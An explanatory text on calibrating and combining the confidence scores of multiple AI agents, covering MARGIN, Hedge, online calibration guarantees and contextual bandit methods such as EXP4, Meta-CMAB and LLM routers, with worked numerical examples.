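A calibration map or stacking formula describes how scores related to correct answers in one set of labelled cases. When the cases change, which researchers call distribution shift, that relation can change too, even if the agents stay the same. For the same 18 language models, Armstrong measured an ECE of 12.8 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and 72.7 points on the harder BigCodeBench. A map fitted to HumanEval and then frozen would have removed only a small part of the error on BigCodeBench.

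If the coordinator finds out afterwards which answers were right, it doesn't have to freeze anything. For each case, it

1. collects the agents' answers and scores, and corrects the scores using past outcomes only;
2. makes the joint decision;
3. learns which agents were right;
4. updates the corrections.

With full feedback, the third step covers every agent, including those whose answers the coordinator rejected. This is realistic for programming tasks, where automated tests can check every program.

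### How MARGIN corrects a score

Armstrong's method, MARGIN, divides each model's stated confidence into three bands: below one third, from one third to two thirds, and above. For each band it keeps a moving average of the model's accuracy and another of its stated confidence. When an outcome arrives, only the band that contained the stated confidence changes:

new accuracy = 0.96 × old accuracy + 0.04 × outcome,

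new mean confidence = 0.96 × old mean confidence + 0.04 × stated confidence,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer's influence shrinks by 4% with every later answer in the band, so the averages reflect roughly the last 25.

The correction is the ratio of accuracy to mean confidence. Suppose a model's top band has an accuracy of 0.60 and a mean confidence of 0.90. The ratio is 0.67, which turns a stated 0.90 into 0.60. If the answer is wrong, the accuracy average falls to 0.576, and the next stated 0.90 becomes 0.576. A right answer would have raised the average to 0.616.

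A band with few answers gives an unreliable ratio, so MARGIN blends it with the model's overall ratio across all three bands. The band's own ratio gets a weight of n/(n + 100), where n is the number of answers in the band so far. With 50 answers, a band ratio of 0.67 and an overall ratio of 0.80, the blend is 0.76, and a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.68. Both averages in each band start at the band's midpoint, so a new model's scores are not changed at first.

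The corrected scores, capped at 1, then go into a confidence-weighted vote. A log-odds pool might use them better, as in the example of the three students, but Armstrong tests only the vote.

### Why failures shouldn't count for more

It may seem prudent to lower a model's score quickly after a failure and raise it slowly after a success. Armstrong proves that this biases the accuracy estimate even if the model never changes. Let θ be the true accuracy, μ the current estimate, and a and d the learning rates after right and wrong answers. (MARGIN uses 0.04 for both.) A right answer raises the estimate by a(1 − μ), and a wrong one lowers it by dμ. The average estimate settles where the two balance:

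θa(1 − μ) = (1 − θ)dμ, so μ = aθ / (aθ + d(1 − θ)).

This equals θ only if a = d. If failures count twice as much as successes, a model that is right 80% of the time gets an estimate of 67%, and one that is right half the time gets 33%. The estimated odds are always a/d times the true odds, which is the same error as assuming the wrong base rate.

The proof assumes independent outcomes and constant accuracy, but the effect also appeared in Armstrong's experiments. With rates of 0.02 after a success and 0.08 after a failure, ECE rose from 2.9 to 27.4 points on fairly easy programming tasks. On BigCodeBench, where the models usually failed, it rose only from 13.1 to 16.8, and the difference was inconclusive. The formula also gives a smaller bias for models that are nearly always wrong.

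### Tests with changing tasks

Armstrong tested adaptation on the pool's nine cloud-hosted models, which came from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, MiniMax and GLM families. In four tests, the models answered one set of tasks and then another. Two of these tests moved from basic programming exercises (HumanEval in one, MBPP in the other) to BigCodeBench. The third moved from science and mathematics questions in MMLU to business questions in the harder MMLU-Pro, and the fourth from school mathematics (GSM8K) to competition problems (MATH). Two further tests kept the original programs but checked them more strictly.

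MARGIN competed with five other online methods, which received the same outcomes and also carried their estimates across the change:

- Online Platt scaling adjusts a slope and an offset slightly after each outcome.
- The decayed histogram keeps a moving average of accuracy in each of ten bins, with a memory of about 50 answers.
- The sliding histogram uses the accuracy in each bin over the model's last 200 answers.
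- Windowed replacement ignores the stated confidence and reports the model's accuracy over its last 200 answers.
- Windowed scaling multiplies the stated confidence by the ratio of accuracy to mean confidence over the same 200 answers.

The table gives the ECE after each change, in percentage points.

| | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | MMLU to MMLU-Pro | GSM8K to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
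| Stated confidence | 66.8 | 66.8 | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| MARGIN | 13.0 | 11.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Online Platt scaling | 15.3 | 13.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Decayed histogram | 28.1 | 25.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Sliding histogram | 41.1 | 37.9 | 7.2 | 8.7 |
| Windowed scaling | 41.4 | 38.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Windowed replacement | 43.5 | 40.4 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

MARGIN clearly beat all five methods in both changes to BigCodeBench. In the change to MMLU-Pro, it clearly beat four of them, and the comparison with the fifth, online Platt scaling, was inconclusive (95% interval for the difference −1.20 to +0.42). In mathematics, its only clear advantage was over Platt scaling, and that was barely clear. The stricter tests showed no clear difference between MARGIN and any of the five methods.

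Much of MARGIN's advantage probably comes from its short memory. BigCodeBench supplied at most 144 answers per model, so even at the end of the test, a window of 200 still contained results from the easier tasks. When Armstrong gave MARGIN a similarly long memory by lowering its learning rate to 0.005, its ECE after the change from HumanEval was 47.1, worse than any of the five. At a rate of 0.02, which matches the decayed histogram's memory, MARGIN's ECE was 22.7, compared with 28.1 for the histogram. (Armstrong processed the answers in a slightly different order in the learning-rate tests, but this changed MARGIN's usual result by only 0.1.) The design of the correction therefore seems to help, but less than the table suggests.

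The three bands contributed little. A single band did as well on BigCodeBench, perhaps because the models rarely stated low confidence. Removing the blending made no clear difference in the four changes in the table and lowered the error in both stricter tests.

A moving average with a short memory fluctuates more, even when the agent's accuracy is constant. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, the accuracy estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.07 at a rate of 0.04 and 0.02 at a rate of 0.005. The faster rate is useful when conditions change, because the estimate adjusts sooner. The detector from the earlier section falls from 90% to 60% accuracy in fog. After 75 answers in fog, the estimate is down to 0.61 at the faster rate but is still 0.81 at the slower rate.

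MARGIN did worse when it started with no history. In that setting, four of the five alternatives had a lower ECE on BigCodeBench, by 3.8 to 9.0 points. A likely reason is that the windowed methods had no outdated results to discard, while MARGIN had to move away from its optimistic starting values 4% at a time.

### Effects on the joint decision

In separate tests, all 18 models answered the same programming tasks, and the vote used either stated or corrected confidence. MARGIN started each benchmark with no history.

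| Share of tasks solved by the chosen program | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 94.5% | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| MARGIN | 95.3% | 92.3% | 27.9% |

The gains of 4.3 points on MBPP and 14.0 on BigCodeBench were clear, while the gain on HumanEval was inconclusive. These figures were affected by how the coordinator broke ties. With stated confidence, the leading programs tied on 60 to 79% of tasks, and the coordinator chose the one whose model came first in a fixed order of names. Breaking ties at random would have made the gains 8.8, 10.6 and 12.8 points, all clear.

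On BigCodeBench, where more confident models tended to be less accurate, correction also made comparing two models' confidence scores more useful. When one program passed and the other failed, the passing one had the higher score 63% of the time, up from 42% before correction. These tests compare MARGIN only with uncorrected confidence. Armstrong acknowledges that they don't show that voting beats using the strongest model alone.

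The results depend heavily on full feedback. Armstrong repeated the tests with changing tasks, but after each change revealed only whether the model with the highest corrected confidence was right. MARGIN's ECE on BigCodeBench rose from 13.0 to 46.5 when BigCodeBench followed HumanEval, and from 11.9 to 41.8 when it followed MBPP. The other models' corrections still reflected the easier tasks. All five alternatives had higher errors, so a different correction rule is unlikely to be enough. The next section covers bandit methods, which deal with this kind of feedback.

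MARGIN corrects each agent separately, so even with full feedback, the vote still counts a copied agent twice. Armstrong's theorem doesn't cover shared errors because it concerns one model's accuracy estimate within one band.

### Hedge

Another approach leaves the scores alone and learns which agents to follow. Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, starts with equal weights for all agents. After each case, it multiplies every agent's weight by a factor that depends on the agent's loss,

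wᵢ ← wᵢ × exp(−η × lossᵢ),

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or any other number from 0 to 1, such as a Brier score. The learning rate η sets how fast the weights change. The coordinator then follows one agent, drawn at random with probabilities equal to the weights.

Suppose η is 0.1, and after 100 cases agent A has made 40 errors while B and C have made 30 each. A then has a weight of 0.16, and B and C have 0.42 each. After 500 cases at the same error rates, A's weight is below 0.004.

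Regret is the coordinator's total loss minus that of the best single agent in hindsight. With n agents, T cases and a suitable η, Hedge's expected regret is at most

√(½T ln n),

whatever the sequence of cases. For ten agents and 10,000 cases, that is about 107 extra errors, or 1.1 per hundred cases. The guarantee doesn't assume that the agents' errors are independent, so copies of an agent can't invalidate it.

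But Hedge doesn't calibrate the agents' scores. If the best agent always reports 0.95 and is right 60% of the time, Hedge will shift its weight to that agent and report 0.95 too. Its benchmark is also only the best single agent, which a combination can beat. In the example with A, B and C, the best agent is right 70% of the time, while a log-odds pool of corrected scores is right 74% of the time.

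The coordinator can raise the benchmark by treating combination rules as extra agents. In the fifteen-case example, it couldn't tell from the scores whether to average them or to answer "positive" only when both agents did, but it can learn this from outcomes. Suppose Hedge chooses between the two rules over 1,000 cases that follow the pattern of either set. The better rule makes about 133 errors and Hedge adds at most 19 on average, for a total of at most about 152, compared with 200 for either agent alone.

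Hedge also adapts slowly to a shift because its weights depend on total past losses. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and another 70%, and their accuracies swap after 1,000 cases. The first agent has made about 200 fewer errors by then, so the second needs about another 1,000 cases to catch up. Versions of Hedge that gradually discount old losses respond faster.

### Calibration guarantees for any sequence

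Calibration also has guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes. The theory treats forecasting as a game of T rounds. In each round, a forecaster states a probability while an opponent decides whether the event happens. The opponent knows the forecaster's method and all earlier rounds, but not the current forecast. Since the opponent can choose any pattern of outcomes, the guarantees cover every kind of distribution shift.

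The forecaster must randomise to keep ECE low against such an opponent. If the opponent could predict every forecast, it could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise. Every forecast would then differ from the observed frequency by at least 0.5.

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomised forecaster can keep its expected total calibration error over T rounds, which is ECE times T, to the order of $T^{2/3}$. ECE therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. In 2025, Dagan and colleagues proved that an exponent below 2/3 is possible, but did not give its value. Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit value, about 0.663, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound on ECE over 10,000 rounds from 0.046 to 0.045. No method can guarantee an exponent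 below about 0.544, so the bound may still be improved.

Part of the difficulty is that ECE can change sharply when forecasts barely change. If half of all events happen, a constant forecast of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Changing each forecast by a different tiny amount puts each case in its own group and raises the ECE to about 0.5. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) study a measure that avoids this by letting errors at nearby forecasts offset each other. Forecasters could already keep its total over T forecasts to the order of √T, and Ji and Gu prove that no method can guarantee a lower order.

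The proof uses an opponent that makes the event more likely when past forecasts have been too low overall. To cancel this error, the forecaster has to forecast above the event's true probability, which creates a new error. With plain coin flips, the forecaster could cancel past errors while adding almost no new error.

Calibration distance, a related measure, is the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues published a deterministic algorithm that keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 on any sequence of T cases. Over 10,000 cases, that is an average of at most about 0.02 per forecast.

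A guarantee of calibration doesn't make forecasts useful. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, point out that a forecaster can achieve calibration without knowing anything about what produces the outcomes. The guarantee also covers a forecaster's whole sequence of forecasts, so its current scores can still be miscalibrated. An agent that always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated over two equal periods if it is right 90% of the time in the first and 50% in the second.

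### Calibrating and choosing at the same time

Foster and Sergiu Hart proposed a more useful target, which they call calibeating: matching the Brier score an agent would have had with perfect calibration in hindsight. For agent B in the first section, that means lowering the score from 0.195 to 0.15.

A simple method comes close. Whenever the agent reports a score, the coordinator replaces it with the share of right answers so far among cases with that same score. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, give a bound for many proper scores. For the Brier score, it implies that the result exceeds the target by at most

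s(ln T + 1)/T,

where s is the number of different scores the agent uses. With ten scores and 10,000 cases, the excess is at most 0.01. An agent whose scores never repeat would first need to round them, because otherwise each case would have its own perfect correction in hindsight and the target would be zero.

To handle several agents, Chen and colleagues apply such a correction to each one and combine the results with Hedge or a similar algorithm. Under the Brier score, the total extra loss relative to the best recalibrated agent grows in proportion to ln n + s ln T, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) had already presented a method whose extra loss grows logarithmically with the number of agents, but that loss grows much faster with the number of cases.

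The combined forecast may still be miscalibrated, so Hu, Tian and Yang recalibrate it as a last step. This step keeps the expected ECE below a chosen ε and raises the Brier score by at most ε² on average. The number of cases it needs is proportional to 1/ε³, so halving the permitted ECE takes eight times as many. They prove that no method can meet both limits with fewer cases, up to a constant factor.

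### Correcting the pool over time

A pool's calibration can drift even if every agent stays calibrated, because the correlation between agents can change. The average of five agents with a correlation of 0.5, for example, needed stretching by a factor of 1.67. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the right factor is only 1.09, and a map fitted before the rise would make the pool overconfident. Correcting agents one at a time, as MARGIN does, would miss this change, but it would show up in the pool's own outcomes.

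In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) update the map for the pooled forecast after each outcome. They work with forecasts of quantities, which give a probability for every range of values. One version uses the beta transform from the section on averaging and moves its two parameters slightly in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score. Another uses a more flexible curve, which in simulations corrected errors that the beta transform couldn't.

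Such updates always lag, because a change must affect the outcomes before the map can adjust to it. Wu and Griffin therefore add a neural network that adjusts the map using the shape of the current pooled forecast, which is available before the outcome. This version had the best log score in simulations where the miscalibration switched back and forth between patterns.

They also tested the methods on forecasts of nine exchange rates and US inflation. Recalibration generally improved calibration, but accuracy improved most where the original forecasts were badly miscalibrated. Their analysis explains this by showing that no map can raise the expected log score by more than a measure of the pool's current miscalibration. A nearly calibrated pool therefore has little to gain, and a poorly fitting map can make its forecasts worse.

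## Bandit methods for learning which agent to trust

MARGIN's calibration error more than tripled when the coordinator received feedback only on whether the selected model was right. Many deployed systems get no better feedback. A clinic sees how a patient responds to the treatment it gave, but not how the patient would have responded to another. A company that sends each question to a single language model gets no ratings for the answers other models would have written.

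Choosing well under these conditions is called a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each of T rounds, the coordinator picks one of K actions and sees only that action's reward, assumed to lie between 0 and 1. In a contextual bandit, it first sees features of the case, such as a patient's symptoms. To find out which actions are good, the coordinator must sometimes explore by trying ones that look worse. As with Hedge, regret can be measured against the best single agent in hindsight, but some bandit methods measure it against the best action in each case.

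Bandit feedback is sometimes as informative as full feedback. If the two actions are the answers "yes" and "no", learning that "yes" was wrong also shows that "no" was right, and therefore which agents were right. The coordinator can then use the full-feedback methods of the previous section. With more than two answers, a coordinator that chooses wrongly doesn't learn which answer was right. When each action has its own outcome, as with treatments, the coordinator learns nothing about the alternatives even if the chosen action succeeds.

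### EXP4 step by step

EXP4, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 2002, extends Hedge to this setting. For each case,

1. every agent n gives advice ξ, a probability for each action;
2. the coordinator averages the advice, giving agent n a weight proportional to exp(wₙ), and so gets a probability p for each action;
3. it draws one action at random from these probabilities and receives a reward r;
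4. it updates every agent's log-weight, using the advice and the probability for the action it took:

wₙ ← wₙ + γ × r × ξₙ / p,

where γ is the learning rate.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and three agents start with equal weights. They assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0 to one treatment, which average to 0.25. The coordinator draws this treatment, and it works (r = 1).

| | Advice for the chosen treatment | Increase in log-weight | New share of the weight |
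|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.2 | 36.7% |
| Agent 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 33.2% |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 30.1% |

If the treatment had failed, no weight would have changed. In this version, agents lose ground only when advice that others gave pays off.

Dividing by p makes up for the missing feedback. The coordinator would see this treatment's result only a quarter of the time, so each result it sees counts four times. On average, every agent gets the same credit as it would under full feedback.

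The drawback is high variance. Suppose an agent puts all its advice on an action that always gives a reward of 1, and the learner chooses that action with probability p. If p is 0.25, the agent's estimated reward is 4 in a quarter of rounds and 0 in the rest. If p is 0.01, the estimate is 100 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. Both average 1, but in the second case a single round can change the weights drastically.

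EXP4's expected regret against the best single agent is of the order of √(KT ln N), where N is the number of agents. Hedge's bound has no factor of K, so bandit feedback requires about K times as many cases for the same average regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) mentions a naive alternative: treat the agents as the actions and follow one at a time. The number of agents then replaces K in the bound. The resulting bound is much worse for 32 agents and two treatments, but better for two agents and 32 treatments.

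### The EXP4.P correction

A bound on expected regret still allows some runs with very high regret. In *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010), Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues point out that EXP4's average regret per case can be on the order of T^(−1/4), where T is the number of cases. Ignoring constants, that is 10 lost rewards per hundred cases when T is 10,000, compared with 1 per hundred if total regret grew as √T.

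Their version, EXP4.P, makes two changes. It gives every action a minimum probability of √(ln N/(KT)), which limits how large 1/p can get. It also adds a bonus to each agent's estimated reward, in proportion to

v = Σₖ ξₖ/pₖ,

where the sum runs over all the actions. This is an upper bound on the variance of the agent's estimate. With two actions, an agent whose advice matches the average has v = 2, while one that puts everything on an action with p = 0.05 has v = 20. The second agent's advice has rarely been put to the test, so EXP4.P gives it the benefit of the doubt. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) describes this as combining EXP4 with upper confidence bounds, a standard bandit technique that favours uncertain options.

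With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of EXP4.P is at most

6√(KT ln(N/δ)),

provided that one of the agents chooses at random and T isn't tiny. For ten agents, ten actions and 95% certainty, that is 4.4 lost rewards per hundred over a million cases. Over 10,000 cases it is 44 per hundred, which guarantees next to nothing. Algorithms usually do better than such bounds, but the bounds do show how much more data bandit feedback can take.

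The minimum probability also forces the coordinator to keep taking worse actions. With the same ten agents and ten actions over 10,000 cases, the minimum is about 0.005, so even if one action is clearly best, the coordinator takes one of the other nine about 4% of the time. That is more acceptable in a recommender system than in a hospital, where a wrong choice can do more harm.

Simpler ways of exploring do worse. One is to choose at random for a while and then follow whichever agent did best, which gives a regret of the order of T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2). Another is to keep a set of agents that might still be the best and choose with equal probability among the actions they recommend. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a case where the regret of this method grows in proportion to T. One action always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and in each round one randomly chosen agent recommends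 the bad action. All the agents are good, so none is dropped, and the coordinator takes the bad action half the time.

### Adding the agents' confidence

EXP4 treats an agent's advice as the probabilities of choosing each answer, not as confidence that each answer is correct. Suppose a calibrated agent gives answer X a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3. If it submits these probabilities as its advice and the coordinator follows them, the coordinator answers X 70% of the time and is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Always answering X would be right in 70%. The agent should therefore put all its advice on X, but then the advice no longer shows how confident the agent was.

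Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, in *How Expert Confidence Can Improve Collective Decision-Making in Contextual Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, added confidence to EXP4.P as a separate input in 2020. They compared the result with a weighted vote, in which each agent's advice gets a weight of

ln(c/(1 − c)),

where c is the agent's confidence. This is the log-odds weighting from the example of the three students. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the vote counts the advice against the action it recommends. The theory behind these weights covers choices between two options, and Abels and colleagues extend them to more.

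Their own method, EXP4.P+CON, multiplies each agent's learned weight by c/(1 − c), where c is the agent's confidence, before averaging the advice. On a log scale, this adds the log-odds of the agent's confidence to the log of the weight learned from outcomes, so confidence serves as a prior that later outcomes can override.

The paper tests two kinds of confidence. Global confidence is one number per agent, based on its regret over many cases and scaled so that a perfect agent gets 1, a random one 0.5 and the worst possible one 0. Case-by-case confidence changes with the context. It is

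c = 0.5 + ½(1 − σ),

where σ is the agent's own uncertainty, from 0 to 1, about the option in question. A σ of 0.2 gives a confidence of 0.9. This σ mostly reflects how much experience the agent has with similar cases, so c isn't a measured probability of being right.

The paper also tries value advice, in which an agent estimates each treatment's reward separately and the coordinator rewards agents for small squared errors. When agents give probabilities instead, an agent that knows only some of the treatments must still spread its probabilities over all of them, so its ignorance of one treatment distorts its advice on the others.

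The agents were all simulated, each a bandit algorithm trained on 100 cases from its own quarter of a two-dimensional space of contexts. Abels and colleagues then tested the group on 1,000 new cases drawn from anywhere in the space, and repeated this 1,000 times. They report two extreme settings, one with 32 agents and two options, the other with two agents and 32 options.

Value advice helped EXP4.P when there were many agents and few options, but hurt it when there were few agents and many options. Global confidence generally improved both EXP4.P and the vote, and it improved the vote more. With 32 agents, case-by-case confidence worked better than global confidence. With only two agents, neither method did much better than the better agent.

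Abels and colleagues then added random noise to the confidence scores. At a noise level of 0.1, a true confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. At a level of 10, almost all values from 0 to 1 are about equally likely. As the noise increased, the vote got much worse and EXP4.P+CON got somewhat worse. As a rule of thumb, they suggest preferring EXP4.P when confidence is likely to be noisy, and ignoring the scores when they are extremely noisy.

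Learning probably explains only part of that difference. When noise pushes a good agent's confidence down to 0.3, the vote gives that agent a negative weight, so its good advice counts against the option it recommends. EXP4.P+CON only gives the agent a smaller weight. A vote that set negative weights to zero would have been a fairer comparison.

EXP4.P+CON can cope poorly with overconfidence, which is a consistent error rather than random noise. In the earlier example with agents A, B and C, A's confidence of 0.95 multiplies its weight by 19, while B's and C's confidence of 0.7 multiplies theirs by 2.3. A therefore starts with 80% of the total weight, although it is the least accurate of the three. By a rough calculation with the settings for a run of 1,000 cases, A would keep more than half of the weight for about the first 700 cases. Abels and colleagues leave biased confidence to future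 work.

### Competing with the best combination

Like Hedge, EXP4 and EXP4.P are designed to match the best single agent. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a higher target, the best weighted sum of the agents' advice.

Meta-CMAB treats the agents' advice as the context of a new bandit problem. Each agent estimates the reward of every option. The coordinator predicts an option's reward as a weighted sum of those estimates and fits the weights by regression to the rewards observed so far. When the options are possible answers and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimates are probabilities and Meta-CMAB becomes a form of stacking that works with bandit feedback. Weights can be negative, so the coordinator can also use the estimates of an agent that is reliably wrong.

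The best-performing version explores where its predictions are least certain. This happens when the coordinator has rarely encountered the current pattern of agreement and disagreement among the agents, such as when two agents that usually agree disagree.

The higher target isn't always worth pursuing. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the regret bounds relative to the best possible choice are

√(KT) + ζT for EXP4-IX, a later variant of EXP4, and

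√(NT) + ε√N × T for Meta-CMAB.

Here ζ is the largest error in the best agent's reward estimates, and ε is the same for the best weighted sum. The second term dominates in the long run. With 16 agents, √N is 4, so Meta-CMAB has the better guarantee only if ε is less than a quarter of ζ. That is hard to achieve when the agents share errors. The paper shows that if each agent has a mean squared error of a and every pair's errors have a covariance of c, the average of N agents has a mean squared error of (a − c)/N + c. Adding agents therefore can't bring the error below c.

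In simulations, Meta-CMAB nevertheless did best overall. Abels and colleagues varied the number of agents and options from 4 to 128 and the agents' quality from perfect to perfectly wrong. On average, Meta-CMAB overtook the best single agent after about 100 cases. It failed only when all the agents gave random advice. A simple average did about as well when every agent was better than random. Splitting the agents into two groups of near-copies worsened the results of Meta-CMAB and the simple average, but not those of the methods that follow one agent.

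Three tests used people's judgements, with four people in each group.

| Task | Options | Cases per group | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this smile real? | 2 | about 250 | Meta-CMAB |
| How relevant is this web page? | 3 | about 30 | Meta-CMAB |
| Which emotion is strongest? | 6 | 20 | simple average |

Meta-CMAB beat the best person in two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the people were all fairly good and similar to each other, which suits averaging. For the smile and web page tasks, the true answer was often missing, so the researchers used a fifth person's answer instead. Those results therefore partly measure how well a method predicts another person's opinion.

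### Agents that are good at different cases

Like linear stacking, Meta-CMAB uses the same set of agent weights in every case. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) lets the weights vary by dividing the cases with a decision tree and running a separate copy of a method such as Meta-CMAB in each branch. For example, the tree might first split patients by age and then split the older ones by symptom.

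The algorithm evaluates a possible split by estimating how much reward the separate copies would have earned on past cases. Rewards are known only for the actions it took, so it divides each reward by the probability it had of choosing that action, as EXP4 does.

Splitting slows learning because each branch learns from fewer cases. If regret over T cases grows as √T, an unnecessary split into two equal halves multiplies it by √2. A split therefore helps only if it raises the best achievable reward per case by more than 0.41 times the current average regret. If that average is 0.10 after 1,000 cases, the split must gain at least 0.041 per case. After 4,000 cases, the average regret has halved to 0.05, and a gain of 0.021 is enough.

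The experiments used standard classification datasets and simulated agents. The researchers divided the cases into 1, 4, 16 or 64 regions, and in each region an agent gave either honest advice or deliberately bad advice. With more than one region, ordinary Meta-CMAB failed to learn. The expertise trees did best of the methods that had to find the regions. With a single region, they did almost as well as Meta-CMAB, so searching for unnecessary splits reduced performance only slightly. Irrelevant features had a larger effect on a faster version that can't undo its splits.

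Agents that switch between honesty and sabotage are an extreme test that favours trees. Real agents are more likely to go from good to mediocre, so each split would help less. Even a method that knew the regions in advance got less reward as the number of regions grew, because 1,000 cases spread over 64 regions leave about 16 for each.

A later paper from the same group, *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making* (2024), turns to judgements about fake news.

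### Learning when to ask another agent

Unlike the methods so far, the one in *Distributed Online Learning via Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (Tekin and van der Schaar, 2013) doesn't need a coordinator that sees every agent's advice. Each agent has several classifiers and receives its own stream of cases. For each case, it either uses one of its classifiers or takes a small penalty to ask another agent, which then chooses one of its own. Agents know the maximum number of classifiers the others have, but not which ones. This would suit companies that want to detect cyber-attacks together without revealing their security software.

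Each agent divides the possible contexts into cells and keeps separate averages for each. When a case arrives, it takes the first of these steps that applies:

1. If it has tried one of its own classifiers too few times in this cell, it tries that one.
2. If another agent has had too little practice in this cell, it sends that agent the case but ignores the result when rating it.
3. If it has too few results from another agent that has practised enough, it asks that agent and records the result.
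4. Otherwise, it picks whatever has the highest average reward after costs.

Without the second step, agents would misjudge each other. Suppose agent A's best classifier is right 80% of the time on some kind of case. Agent B has two classifiers, which are right 60% and 90% of the time, and asking B lowers A's reward by 0.05. While B is still trying both equally, it is right 75% of the time, so A would get an average reward of 0.70 from asking and might stop. Once B has learned which classifier is better, the average reward from asking rises to 0.85.

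Tekin and van der Schaar prove that each agent's average reward approaches what it would earn if it knew how good every classifier was. Convergence can be slow when there are many cells. Dividing each feature into ten slices gives 100 cells for two features and 100,000 for five. A second version of the algorithm makes the cells smaller only where many cases arrive.

The agents never combine their answers, so the benchmark is again the best single choice, although that choice can differ from cell to cell. They also don't exchange confidence scores, but a context can include anything that helps predict rewards. An agent could therefore use its own classifier's confidence as a feature and learn at which confidence levels asking for help is worthwhile.

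Sometimes the reliability of each agent is known in advance. In *Combining Diverse Information for Coordinated Action*, Gordon, Rolf and Tambe consider agents such as medical tests that detect a known share of infections. Suppose that on one dormitory floor, 100 tests that catch 90% of infections return 18 positives, and 100 tests that catch 50% return 10. Both results imply that 20% of residents are infected. The researchers' method gives the more sensitive test more influence when combining such results, because its estimate is less noisy. They found that combining more information did not always improve performance.

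### Indicating whose opinion to trust

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use a bandit to advise teams of one person and one AI system. Its inputs are the features of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the team's intended decision. It predicts the best decision and marks each opinion that matches this prediction as trustworthy. "Trust calibration" here means following the right opinion in each case, not matching probabilities to observed frequencies.

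They tested three bandit algorithms on recorded decisions from earlier experiments. In one, people predicted whether someone would want a second date. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from videos, and the bandit's inputs included the doctor's and the AI's confidence. The table shows the reported rewards converted into the share of decisions that were correct. The dating figures are for the group with medium agreement between people and AI.

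| | Speed dating | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% | 86.6% |
| People with AI advice | 64.2% | 84.7% |
| Linear bandit | 96.5% | 90.0% |
| Decision-tree bandit | 40.0% | 75.4% |
| Neural-network bandit | 81.1% | 95.6% |

The decision tree did best on a third dataset, about whether released defendants would break the terms of their release. Henrique and Santos report overall reward gains of 10 to 38%, using the best algorithm for each dataset. Someone who had to choose an algorithm beforehand could have done worse than the AI alone.

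The best results may also be inflated, because the endoscopy data contain 8,619 decisions about only 504 growths, or about 17 per growth. The researchers shuffled the decisions before replaying them, so the bandit had usually already received the outcome for the same growth. If its inputs, such as the AI's confidence, helped to identify the growth, its performance could partly reflect memorised diagnoses. The dating data probably have the same problem, because the AI was right in exactly 70% of decisions at all three levels of agreement, as it would be if everyone had judged the same few cases. A test on new cases would show whether this repetition inflated the results. The researchers also assumed that outcomes arrive immediately, and they didn't test whether people would follow the indicator.

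### Choosing among language models

Bandit methods have become a common way to decide which language model should answer a question, a task known as routing. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats the question as the context and the models as the actions. Many routers use LinUCB, an algorithm that *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) applies to models that read both images and text. It turns the question into a list of numbers, h, and chooses the model with the highest value of

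predicted reward + α√(hᵀA⁻¹h).

The matrix A summarises the questions the model has answered before, so the second term, the exploration bonus, is large for unfamiliar kinds of question. If one model has a predicted reward of 0.80 and a bonus of 0.02, and another has 0.75 and 0.10, LinUCB chooses the second model because its total is higher (0.85 versus 0.82).

This bonus measures the router's uncertainty about a model, not the model's confidence in its answer. Most of these routers don't use the model's confidence, because obtaining it usually means running the model, and routing is meant to avoid running every model.

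Other routers differ mainly in how they make up for the missing feedback. *OrcaRouter* (2026) starts with data in which every model has answered every question, and switches to bandit feedback after deployment. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) runs one bandit that also uses predicted rewards for the models it didn't choose. Because these predictions can mislead, it runs a second bandit that uses only real rewards, and learns which bandit to follow. In theory, its regret is of the same order as the better bandit's.

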